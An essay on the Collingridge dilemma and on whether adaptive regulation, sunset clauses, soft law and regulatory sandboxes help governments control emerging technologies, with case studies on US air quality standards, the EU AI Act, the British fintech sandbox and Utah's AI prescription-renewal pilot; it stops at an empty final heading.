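# Adaptive regulation, regulatory sandboxes and sunset clauses as answers to the Collingridge dilemma

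## The Collingridge dilemma and the argument for changeable rules

The Collingridge dilemma is that a government could easily steer a technology while it is new but does not yet know enough to say where, and by the time the effects are plain, steering has become difficult. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) as the dilemma of control. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his account of the late stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

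The dilemma combines two problems. The information problem is that nobody can foresee a technology's effects until people use it widely. The power problem is that, once they do, changing it is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's illustration, which compares the motor car in 1908 with the motor car in his own day.

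British parliamentary debates fit his picture of 1908. In July of that year, the MP Cathcart Wason asked the government to consider warning manufacturers that it would soon refuse to register any car able to exceed twenty miles an hour, and Harold Cox asked about banning any vehicle capable of more than fifteen from the public highway (Hansard, 1908). Few Britons then owned a car, and MPs could raise such a rule as a practical option. But they were concerned about dust and damaged road surfaces. In 1905 a member had asked whether a Royal Commission could consider the cottagers who suffered from roadside dust (Hansard, 1905), and Hansard for 1906 records a Devon council's complaint that dust was spoiling crops. Croy lists air pollution, lead in petrol and dependence on a finite fuel as the harms that were impossible to anticipate at that date. The chemist A. J. Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles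 smog to car exhaust only in the 1950s, a case Parson discusses in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. By then Americans had built suburbs, highways and an oil industry around the car.

Entrenchment closed off the easy options. *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (2009) describes how money, infrastructure, working routines and users' habits settle around a technology until redirecting it is very expensive. Collingridge stressed that mature technologies are interdependent, so changing one requires changing many others. Wansley's *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) gives most attention to the political side of entrenchment. Firms organise, social norms form around the product, and a restriction that would have met little resistance at the start acquires powerful opponents.

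### Collingridge's own remedy

Collingridge thought most attempts to escape the dilemma were attempts to predict better, and he considered them hopeless. Early choices about a technology are decisions under ignorance, meaning that the decision-maker cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone assign probabilities to them. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Collingridge held that nobody can prove a decision right in advance, so people should make sure they can find out quickly when it is wrong.

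For such decisions, Collingridge advised preferring the corrigible option. He called a decision corrigible if people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can also undo that damage quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he looked for in a technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. An electricity system made of many small plants gives up some economies of scale, but its owners can drop one design without dropping the whole system. Where nobody could estimate the cost of a later remedy, Collingridge favoured options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake would waste little investment.

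Croy's criticism starts from a point Collingridge admitted, that corrigibility costs money. A developer has to decide how much to spend on monitoring and on the ability to reverse course. The right amount depends on how frequent and how severe the mistakes will be, which nobody knows early on. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of air pollution or of monitoring it. Croy argues that complete ignorance gives no reason to prefer any path of development, including the corrigible ones. He proposes a modest revision, which is that prediction is a matter of degree and a society pursuing several lines of development should make sure that some of them are easy to reverse.

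That objection seems right against corrigibility as a universal rule. It is less effective against the weaker claim that irreversible commitments deserve extra suspicion when little is known, because that claim requires only a rough expectation that some mistakes will be serious.

### From changeable technology to changeable rules

Collingridge wrote mainly about technologies, but later writers have applied the same idea to law. Parson argues that governments will have to adopt some controls under deep uncertainty, and that officials must then be able to tighten, loosen or redirect them as knowledge improves. A George Washington University paper, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), recommends this kind of regulation as the default for emerging technologies. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) includes both flexible regulation and, unlike Collingridge,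 early prediction as ways out of the dilemma. The argument for changeable rules rests on the following premises.

1. Rules made early will contain errors, because lawmakers do not yet know the technology's effects.
2. Waiting for better knowledge gives the technology time to become entrenched.
3. Much of the cost of an early error comes from the difficulty of undoing the rule.
4. Governments should therefore regulate early, with rules that are cheap to revise.

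Premise 1 is the least controversial. Hurwitz and Manne (2020) hold that regulators almost never have enough information to find the best rule when they act. Parson qualifies this by noting that a new technology often does harm through an old mechanism. A novel factory process, for example, may emit a pollutant whose behaviour chemists already understand, so a regulator can write a decent rule on the first attempt. Early errors are more likely where the mechanism of harm is itself new, where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or where one name covers a loose family of techniques. Parson counts artificial intelligence among these loosely defined technologies. A rule that covers whatever is called AI will tend to include some harmless uses and miss some dangerous ones, so premise 1 is more likely to hold for AI than for a chemical plant.

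Wansley supports premise 2 with a mechanism from American administrative law. Before making a rule, an agency must publish a proposal, answer public comments and weigh costs against benefits, and it must then defend the rule in court. Each step requires information that an agency facing a new technology lacks, and firms can add to the burden by flooding the agency with comments. Agencies therefore postpone rulemaking. Wansley's main cases are fracking and electronic cigarettes, neither of which had a powerful coalition behind it before it spread. He concedes that he cannot prove the pattern in the abstract and has to rely on examples.

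Parson's examples suggest a milder conclusion, that waiting makes control more expensive but not impossible, provided that nothing collapses irreversibly in the meantime. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, but they did clean them up. Advocates of control often lost at first and won later, as the harm grew and engineers demonstrated cheaper remedies. How much more expensive control becomes depends on how quickly the technology is adopted. In *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) argue that competition is driving AI systems into use faster than anyone can control them, which would leave less time to catch up slowly, as happened with cars.

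Premise 3 carries a great deal of the argument and has the least evidence behind it. Croy reports that the cost of keeping a decision correctable depends on monitoring, on the damage an error does and on the time correction takes. With the price of the correction itself added, the cost of an early regulatory error breaks down roughly like this:

*cost of an early error = monitoring + (loss per year × years until correction) + price of the correction + losses that no correction recovers*

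A changeable rule shortens the time a mistake stays in force and makes it easier to correct. It also requires more monitoring, and it cannot undo irreversible harm. If an overcautious rule keeps a useful medicine off the market for two years, a swift repeal does not help the patients who died waiting. If a lax rule lets a persistent pollutant into rivers, tightening the rule does not remove what is already there. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for errors whose harm builds up slowly, but weak for errors that do most of their damage at once.

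Making rules easy to revise also has drawbacks. Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, warns that if officials can alter rules at will, people lose the legal certainty they need to plan, and enforcement may become arbitrary. Easy revision also makes rules easier to weaken, which matters if the firms with the most at stake follow each revision most closely.

Some critics agree that early rules are hard to undo, but see this as a reason not to regulate early. The engineer who writes as prof serious (2026) argues in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* that rules based on speculative harms harden mistaken assumptions, protect incumbent firms and obstruct the experiments that would reveal the real risks. He wants governments to build the technical capacity to observe harm and intervene quickly when it appears. The disagreement depends on premise 2. Watching first is the better policy if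 governments can still act quickly once a technology is widespread. If entrenchment prevents that, they will be able to observe the harm, but it will be too expensive to fix.

### A changeable rule and a changeable technology

The most serious difficulty with the argument is that it concerns how easily the law can change, while Collingridge's warning signs all concern the technology, namely its lead times, unit size, capital needs and infrastructure. A legislature able to amend its traffic law overnight in 1960 would still have faced the same roads, refineries and commuters, so the amendment would have been easy to pass but expensive to comply with. On this view, changeable rules answer the information problem, since the law can be updated as knowledge arrives, but not the power problem. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), which treats AI as a complex system that adapts to its regulators,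 likewise warns that incremental adjustment cannot correct some trajectories.

The best reply is that a rule can keep the technology itself changeable if it limits deployment while the regulator learns. Wansley proposes letting an agency organise experiments with a risky new technology and meanwhile impose a temporary moratorium, or some lesser limit, on its use outside them. When the experiments finished, the agency would have to make an ordinary rule or lift the moratorium. The experiments would address the information problem, and the moratorium would stop an industry from entrenching itself before the results are in.

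Something close to this happened in the 1970s, when biologists paused some experiments that recombined DNA from different organisms. Experts assessed the danger, and the work resumed under stricter laboratory safety rules. Parson counts the episode as a possible success, but he notes that conditions were favourable because public funders could impose terms and the researchers were a small community who knew one another. He also allows that the good outcome may have been luck.

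Wansley acknowledges that his proposal does not suit risks that take decades to appear, catastrophic risks that nobody could ethically test by experiment, or technologies whose industries have already mobilised. The last two limits are a problem for applying it to AI, given the pace of adoption that Torreggiani and colleagues describe.

A weaker reply to the objection applies even where no rule holds deployment back. An agency with a rule in force has legal authority, staff and data before trouble starts, and investors who know the terms may tighten have some reason to avoid commitments they couldn't reverse. That would make late change somewhat easier, but only if investors believe the threat. The objection therefore holds against any tool that only makes the rule revisable, but it is much weaker against one that also slows or shapes the technology's spread.

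### Whether broad wording is enough

Another objection to adaptive mechanisms is that they add procedure without adding function, because broad legal principles have long absorbed new cases through interpretation. The duty to take reasonable care, for example, did not need rewriting for the motor car. Schrepel states this objection but rejects it. The objection still has some force for AI. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by Maas on global AI governance, observes that AI mostly accelerates and transforms activities that existing jurisdictions already cover.

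Schrepel answers that interpretation can stretch the terms of a framework but cannot replace the framework when its organising assumption fails, as happened when general-purpose models did not fit a draft EU AI Act that sorted systems by intended purpose. This is a good argument against relying on broad definitions inside a fixed classification, but a weaker one against a standard such as reasonable care, which does not classify anything. A better objection to such a standard is that courts interpret it only when somebody sues, so they learn from harm that has already occurred, one dispute at a time, and nobody has the job of learning sooner. Broad wording may well be enough when an AI system commits a familiar wrong, such as refusing loans on racial grounds. Planned monitoring and revision have more to offer where the old categories do not fit or where victims cannot tell what injured them.

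### The tools and their defaults

The tools differ most clearly in what happens if nobody acts.

| Tool | Definition | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive regulation | Regulation that plans its own revision by setting in advance what officials monitor, when they revisit the rule and who may change it | The rule stays as it is, unless a preset trigger alters it |
| Review clause | A provision that requires an evaluation of a rule by a set date | The rule stays in force |
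| Sunset clause | A provision under which a law, rule or agency ends on a set date unless lawmakers renew it | The law, rule or agency lapses |
| Experimental regulation | A rule or exemption that applies for a limited time or to a limited group so that officials can evaluate its effects | The experiment ends and the ordinary law applies |
| Regulatory sandbox | A scheme in which selected firms test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, with guidance and sometimes relief from rules | The test period and any exemption end |
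| Soft law | Codes, standards, principles and commitments that set expectations but that nobody can directly enforce as law | Nothing changes, because the text never bound anyone |

Legislatures and agencies are busy, so a rule's fate often depends on what happens if they do nothing. A rule with a review clause stays in force unless a firm that dislikes it wins a repeal, whereas a rule with a sunset clause lapses unless its supporters win a renewal. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, proposes that every new regulatory scheme for emerging technologies expire within two years, so that rules with onerous side effects come up for review. Soft law requires the least from a legislature, and Thierer (2022) describes it as already filling the gap left by a slow Congress and overloaded agencies.

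The dilemma raises two questions about each tool, whether it brings knowledge sooner and whether it keeps change practical later. A tool brings knowledge sooner only if it produces some regulatory learning, meaning that the regulator finds out something about the technology, or about its own rules, that it can use to improve those rules. Keeping change practical takes more than a text that is easy to amend. The tool must also leave the technology, and the interests around it, in a state that a government can still realistically change.

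## Adaptive regulation and soft law

Under adaptive regulation, a regulator issues a provisional rule and collects evidence on how it is working. On a set date, or when a measurement crosses a set threshold, a named body decides whether to keep, tighten, loosen or replace the rule, and monitoring starts again. A scheduled review is simple to enforce but may come years after a rule has gone wrong. A measured threshold can prompt a review sooner, but only for changes that the rule's drafters thought to measure.

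Many governments have promised something like this, but few have done it. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, collected 32 American initiatives for revising old rules, most of them in health, safety and the environment. They looked for a prior commitment to re-examine a policy and an organised effort to gather new facts in time for the re-examination. Five programmes met both criteria. Over half the initiatives were ruled out early, including six promises of regular reviews that no agency appeared to have kept. Some agencies had changed rules without gathering new evidence. The road safety agency had studied the effects of its old rules but, as far as its staff knew, had not used the studies to revise them.

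### The American air quality standards

The most developed of the five is the system for limiting air pollution. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides how much of each of six common pollutants outdoor air may contain. In 1977 Congress required the EPA to review each limit every five years, with a first deadline in 1980. EPA scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, a committee of outside specialists checks the summary, and policy staff then advise the head of the agency on whether to change the limit. The scientific stage is kept separate from the policy stage to prevent political pressure from influencing how the evidence is interpreted.

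EPA has rarely kept to the timetable. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the agency had finished one of the six reviews by the end of 1980. Two more came four years late, and EPA expected to complete the other three in 1989. The auditors blamed slow rounds of review, managers who waited for the next study, and turnover among the agency's leaders. In *American Lung Association v. Browner* (1994), a federal judge in Arizona found that EPA had last reviewed the science on airborne particles almost twelve years earlier, and wrote that the agency had "nullified the congressional scheme".

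EPA's *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* lists the dates of the particle standards. Levels are in micrograms per cubic metre of air.

| Decision | Main change to the health standard | Years since the last decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Limit covers particles under 10 microns instead of all suspended dust | 16 |
| 1997 | New limits for particles under 2.5 microns, with an annual level of 15 | 10 |
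| 2006 | Daily limit for fine particles falls from 65 to 35 | 9 |
| 2013 | Annual limit for fine particles falls to 12 | 6 |
| 2020 | No change | 8 |
| 2024 | Annual limit for fine particles falls to 9, outside the schedule | 3 |

Every scheduled decision on particles was late. Reviews of the other pollutants kept a little closer to schedule. The latest ozone review took about five years, those for lead and nitrogen oxides eight, and the one for sulphur dioxide nine, according to the dates in *NAAQS* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block. In April 2026 reviews were overdue for five of the six pollutants, and nobody had gone to court to force them. Environmental groups used to bring such suits, but they now expected to dislike the result. Meeting a statutory review date therefore depends on somebody who wants the review and can compel it.

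EPA still learned a great deal from the late reviews. Early policy targeted visible black smoke. Research then tied the worst health effects to much smaller particles, and EPA changed both what it measured and how much it allowed. Congress had funded some of that research to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that Clean Air Act rules produce about three-quarters of the measured benefits of all US regulation, and that particle control accounts for 90 percent of that share. If those figures are even roughly right, a review four years late is worth far more than no review. McCray and colleagues suggest that a cycle longer than five years might be adequate, and a House committee has passed a bill to make it ten, according to Mondaq's *House Committee Passes Significant Clean Air Act Amendments*.

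EPA can also act between reviews, as it did in 2024, when it lowered the limit on fine particulate matter after new studies appeared. The next administration asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike down that revision, arguing that any change needs a full review of the science. The court refused in June 2026, reasoning that such a requirement would prevent the agency from responding promptly to new research. But *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) notes that EPA had still not listed the areas that exceed the new limit. Until it does, those areas have no duty to draw up plans for meeting it.

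### Adaptive regulation as the default

Air pollution was an old problem when Congress set up this cycle. Arden Rowell and Jonathan Wiener, both law professors, want the same approach to be the starting point for new technologies. Their paper of September 2026, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, attributes four features to emerging technologies:

1. Little information exists at the start.
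2. The technology keeps changing.
3. It may carry extreme risks or extreme opportunities, the "tails" of the range of outcomes.
4. People may react to regulation, for instance by evading it or by organising against it.

Rowell and Wiener base their case for making adaptive regulation the default on the first two features. When information is scarce and the technology keeps changing, they argue, regulators should plan to update their rules. For tail risks, they recommend that regulators first specify the extreme outcome and then use scenario planning, so that officials have at least imagined it in advance. For the fourth feature, they advise preparing to live with some of the risk as well as trying to prevent it.

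Rare catastrophes need separate treatment because learning from error fails when the first error is irreversible. Airborne particles harm many people every year, so researchers can compare cities, measure the damage and recommend a lower limit. They have nothing to compare for a rare catastrophe. If a disaster has a yearly probability *p*, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. There would still be about a one in twenty chance of ten years without a disaster if *p* were 26 percent, and of thirty years if *p* were about 10 percent. A regulator who loosened the rules after a decade without a disaster would be relying on very weak evidence. Kolt (2024) wants AI policy to cover such events as well as everyday harms, and cites COVID-19 as a demonstration of the harm caused by overlooking them.

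Marchant and Stevens propose making errors less damaging by shifting effort from predicting harm to resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage from a bad outcome and help people detect it early. This is sensible where damage spreads slowly enough to contain. Another approach is to limit how far a risky activity can go until the regulator has learned more about it, as a moratorium does. Both approaches require someone to decide early, when information is scarcest, which technologies carry a small chance of extreme harm, and Collingridge distrusted this kind of prediction.

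However, officials only have to judge whether an irreversible disaster is plausible, which is easier than estimating how likely it is. They will sometimes be wrong, and excessive caution could forfeit a large benefit, since the tails Rowell and Wiener describe include extreme opportunities too. Adaptive regulation seems a sound default for harms that people can observe and survive. For other harms, it needs an outer limit that regulators do not relax merely because nothing has happened yet.

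### The EU AI Act before and after adoption

The EU AI Act was heavily revised twice, once as a draft and once after it became law. The draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by purpose, with heavier duties for uses such as policing or medical diagnosis. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, which did not fit that scheme, and made the strictest duties depend on what a model can do. Schrepel argues that this revision worked only because the Act had not yet passed. He thinks that if it had passed before ChatGPT, its structure would have been based on the wrong categories and hard to change.

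The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change some parts of it without new legislation. Article 7 allows the Commission to add, modify or remove uses on the list of high-risk systems, but additions must fall within areas the list already covers, such as employment or education. Article 51 allows it to change the amount of training computation, now 10²⁵ operations, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object to a change and can extend that by another three.

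These powers suit changes that the drafters could foresee, such as a new kind of hiring software or an outdated number. The Commission could not have used them to create the chapter on general-purpose models. Schrepel similarly argues that the adaptive provisions in eight recent EU digital laws depend too much on the assumption that technology develops predictably.

The second revision, the Digital Omnibus on AI, went through the full legislature. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, it postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready.

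The delay can be read as adaptation, since enforcing duties that nobody knew how to meet would have caused confusion and perhaps added little safety. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the delay to the missing standards and records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Legislators also made the Act stricter in places. They banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and they kept a registration duty that the Commission wanted to remove. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser reject the idea that lawmakers get only one chance to regulate AI, and describe revision as a normal part of regulating anything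 that keeps changing.

The same essay also reports that commentators saw American pressure behind the proposal, and that groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now feared losing protections they had worked hard to win. The Council of the EU's press release on the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, presents the law as a step towards a more competitive Europe. Critics can also point to a transitional rule that Cooley describes. If a company lawfully sells a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting them, unless the design changes materially. The delay gives companies sixteen more months to put such systems on the market and gives their customers time to build them into hiring, lending and schooling.

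By McCray and colleagues' test, the postponement was mostly change without learning. The high-risk duties had never applied, so nobody had evidence on whether they were too strict or too weak. Officials had learned that the standards were late, which is a fair reason to move the date but not to think the duties were mistaken. The postponement will probably delay learning too. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for organising what regulators learn under the Act, lists companies' monitoring of their products and their reports of serious incidents among the main sources of evidence. For high-risk systems, most of that evidence will arrive only once the duties apply.

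The Commission had proposed that the duties start a set number of months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than the present dates. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. That gives companies more certainty, but if the standards are delayed again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027.

The episode also qualifies Schrepel's point about hardening. The EU amended an adopted law in about eight months when enough governments and companies wanted it to, although it did not change the Act's basic structure.

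### Soft law

Eight months is quick for EU legislation but slow compared with AI development. Soft law can move faster because no legislature has to pass it. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Future of Regulation* contrasts this flexibility with the standard procedures for making binding rules. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, adds that in the United States, the First Amendment's protection of speech limits how far the government can formally regulate information businesses. Soft law also crosses borders easily, since a French company and a Canadian one can sign the same text without waiting for a treaty.

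Enforcement is the weak point of soft law. In *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University catalogued 634 soft law programmes for AI published up to 2019. Only about three in ten publicly mentioned any enforcement mechanism. The figures predate ChatGPT and come from a period when many of the texts were lists of principles.

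A later study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored sixteen companies' conduct against promises they had made from 2023 onwards. The average score was about half of the available points. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. The study counted only what companies disclosed, so some may have had good security they did not disclose. But regulators can learn very little from a promise that outsiders cannot check.

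The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), published on 9 November, has the same strengths and weakness. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026) reports that the call remains open to new signatories. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said the text was too weak.

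The alerts are probably the most useful part. If companies do share them, governments will hear about some failures sooner. The Call does not oblige anyone to change a model or slow its release in response to an alert.

A voluntary agreement could come closer to an adaptive rule if companies agreed on measurable limits to what their models can do and showed adequate safeguards before passing each one. Such limits would help with the power problem by holding the technology back while people checked the safeguards. They would also address the tail-risk objection, because they would apply before an accident. Both benefits depend on measuring the right capabilities.

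Rowell and Wiener's fourth feature, people's reactions to regulation, makes a reliable measure hard to find. An AI company can redirect its research around whatever measure a limit uses, whereas the dust that EPA measures does not react to being measured. The EU's computation threshold has this weakness because developers can find ways to get more ability from the same amount of training. The Commission has legal authority to change the threshold when that happens. Under a voluntary agreement, the companies would have to agree on a stricter measure themselves, including any company that was doing well under the old one.

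## Regulatory sandboxes, from finance to AI

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first regulatory sandbox in November 2015 and opened it to applicants in May 2016. According to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022), the idea has since spread to 57 countries. Governments are now adapting sandboxes for AI, but they differ on whether to exempt participating companies from any rules.

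### The British scheme from application to exit

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) describes how a firm passes through the FCA's sandbox. An applicant has to show that its product is genuinely innovative, that British consumers would benefit and that the firm needs the FCA's help. It also needs a test plan with safeguards for customers and a way to compensate them if something goes wrong. Twice a year, the FCA admits about 25 firms and gives each a case officer who helps design the test and explains the rules. The firm then receives a restricted authorisation to serve a limited number of customers, and reports regularly to the FCA. After six months it submits a final report and leaves. Many firms then apply for a permanent authorisation.

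The scheme combines guidance from the case officer with relief from rules, which lets a firm start trading on a small scale before it has full authorisation. Many regulators offer guidance alone through advice offices known as innovation hubs. These hubs are cheaper than a sandbox, and relief can expose customers to extra risk, so the case for a sandbox depends on what live testing and relief add to guidance.

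### What firms gained

Cornelli and colleagues collected data on capital raised by British financial technology firms between 2014 and mid-2019. Firms had entered the sandbox in five successive groups, so they could compare firms already inside with those that would enter later. After entry, the capital firms raised rose by 15 percent, and their probability of raising any rose by 50 percent. A comparison with similar firms that never entered gave almost the same increase in capital. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), the Bank for International Settlements' version of the study, adds that entrants were also more likely to survive and patented more.

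Most of the gain came in the first two quarters after entry, and by the fourth quarter it was small and statistically insignificant. Cornelli and colleagues infer from this timing that investors treated admission as a certificate of quality. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, which suggests that the case officer's advice helped other firms more. Certification and advice could both produce gains without any relief from rules.

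Hellmann and colleagues are more doubtful about the benefit to participants. They paired sandbox firms with similar start-ups and found that the participants did better, but that their lead was no larger after the sandbox than before it. This suggests that the FCA mostly picked stronger companies. However, the fundraising comparison had only 38 pairs, so it could easily miss a gain of 15 percent. It also covered three years on either side of entry, which would dilute an effect that lasted a few months.

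They did find a benefit to other firms. After a start-up entered the sandbox, more new companies appeared in its industry and existing ones raised more money. This may be because competitors can copy a method of compliance once the FCA has accepted it. But sandbox firms were concentrated in industries already crowded with fast-growing start-ups, so some of this growth might have happened anyway.

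These studies measured how companies fared. Cornelli and colleagues cautioned in the final, 2024 version of their paper that their results do not prove that sandboxes improve welfare overall, because raising capital is only one goal alongside consumer welfare and financial stability. Faster funding may even worsen the power problem, since a product sooner gains investors and customers who will defend it. A sandbox helps with the Collingridge dilemma only if the regulator learns enough during the test to offset this effect.

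### Whether regulators learn

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, reviewed a decade of sandboxes in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) and found little evidence on how much regulators learn from them. She gives reasons to expect that they learn little. Participation is voluntary, so regulators see only the firms that apply. They learn nothing about companies that designed their products to comply with existing law or that claim the law does not cover them. An agency that has chosen a firm and helped it also has a stake in its success. If most of the agency's information comes from that firm, officials may gradually adopt the firm's view of the market.

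Allen cites research by Douglas Sarro on Canadian securities regulators, who admitted cryptocurrency trading platforms to their sandbox. The regulators kept giving these platforms special treatment under sandbox arrangements long after the platforms had nominally left. They tended to act on a risk only when it resembled a familiar one or had already hurt customers badly enough to attract public attention. In this case, the sandbox did not give regulators early knowledge of the risks.

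She also cites a 2019 report by the UN Secretary-General's special advocate for inclusive finance and a Cambridge research centre. The report concluded that regulators could resolve most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without live testing, and often more cheaply. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for it had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox needs.

In a 2023 passage that Allen quotes, the law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe argued for AI sandboxes because a regulator can adjust them quickly, whereas a statute such as the EU AI Act takes years to pass and is hard to overhaul. He also expected controlled tests to reveal consumer risks and help regulators write better rules. The industry-wide gains that Hellmann and colleagues found partly answer another of Allen's complaints, that regulators pick winners.

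The UN-backed finding is also consistent with some live testing. An official can establish in a meeting whether a payment app needs a licence, but not how often patients will misunderstand a chatbot's advice. AI raises many questions about use, because a system's behaviour depends on what people ask of it. This makes live testing easier to justify for AI than for a typical financial product. Allen's doubts about the usefulness of generative AI rest partly on examples from 2024, such as a model miscounting the letters in "strawberry", and are now less convincing. Her argument about learning and her point that regulators can study a technology without loosening the rules do not depend on those doubts.

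### The EU's AI sandboxes

The EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one AI sandbox or share one with other states. A company in a sandbox gets supervision and advice, but the Act still applies to it. The main concession, under Article 57, is that authorities may not fine a company for breaching the Act during the test if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The company remains liable for any damage it causes to others. At the end, the authority writes a report that the company can use to help show that it complies with the Act.

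Spain started early, selecting twelve high-risk systems for a pilot in 2025. That December, the national AI supervisor drew on the pilot to publish sixteen guides to complying with the Act, which were useful to companies because the official technical standards were late. The guides explain how to apply the rules, but the pilot could not show whether the rules prevent harm, since its twelve companies were preparing for duties that had not yet begun.

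Other countries had until 2 August 2026 to set up a sandbox. Seven months before that date, the European Commission was still consulting on draft common rules for running the sandboxes, which would let small companies take part free of charge (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*). The Digital Omnibus then gave national authorities another year, until 2 August 2027.

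The new deadline for opening sandboxes leaves little time for the companies that most need advice, because the postponed duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin only four months later. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and runs six-month tests, as Britain does, companies will have to comply before their tests have finished.

A looser model is spreading in sectors where EU law does not yet provide for sandboxes. On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed a recommendation on common principles, less than three months after the Commission proposed it. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, reads the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The recommendation envisages temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks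 for innovators* (2026). Under it, governments should set conditions for taking part, plan how a product will leave the sandbox, and have procedures for stopping tests that fail or could cause harm.

The recommendation is not binding. It encourages cross-border sandboxes, which have a poor record in finance. Allen reports that an international network of regulators received 38 applications for cross-border tests in its first round, and two firms reached live testing. The recommendation's guidance on collecting results and evaluating sandboxes may prove more valuable, given how little anyone knows about what regulators learned from earlier ones.

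### Utah's contract with Doctronic

Utah offers much more relief. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI products. The office has used this power for some dental diagnoses and for a youth therapy programme in schools, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). Its best-known agreement, signed in October 2025, is with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions. The service opened in January 2026.

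The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it, although it is still titled a draft. For twelve months, the state's licensing division will not take action against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, provided the company keeps to the agreement. Doctronic may request one extension of up to twelve months. Patients can still sue if the system harms them, and privacy law still applies. Each month Doctronic must report how many requests the system accepted and refused and how often doctors agreed with it. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. The office or the company can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

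A state cannot waive federal law, so the pilot also depends on the US Food and Drug Administration not intervening. The agency has signalled that it does not plan to, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the label or bottle. The system checks a prescription network for a more recent version and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It can then authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the system may renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, which treat chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

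Doctors' involvement shrinks in three phases. The Utah Department of Commerce described their role in an April 2026 letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, and the pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems gives the number of patients.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Review renewals soon after the system issues them |
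| 3 | All later patients until the agreement ends | Check a random sample |

The system must perform safely in each phase before the next begins, which is a good way to limit early mistakes. Accounts of the second phase differ, however. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of only 10 percent of cases, which would end most human review after 250 patients.

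### The first five months

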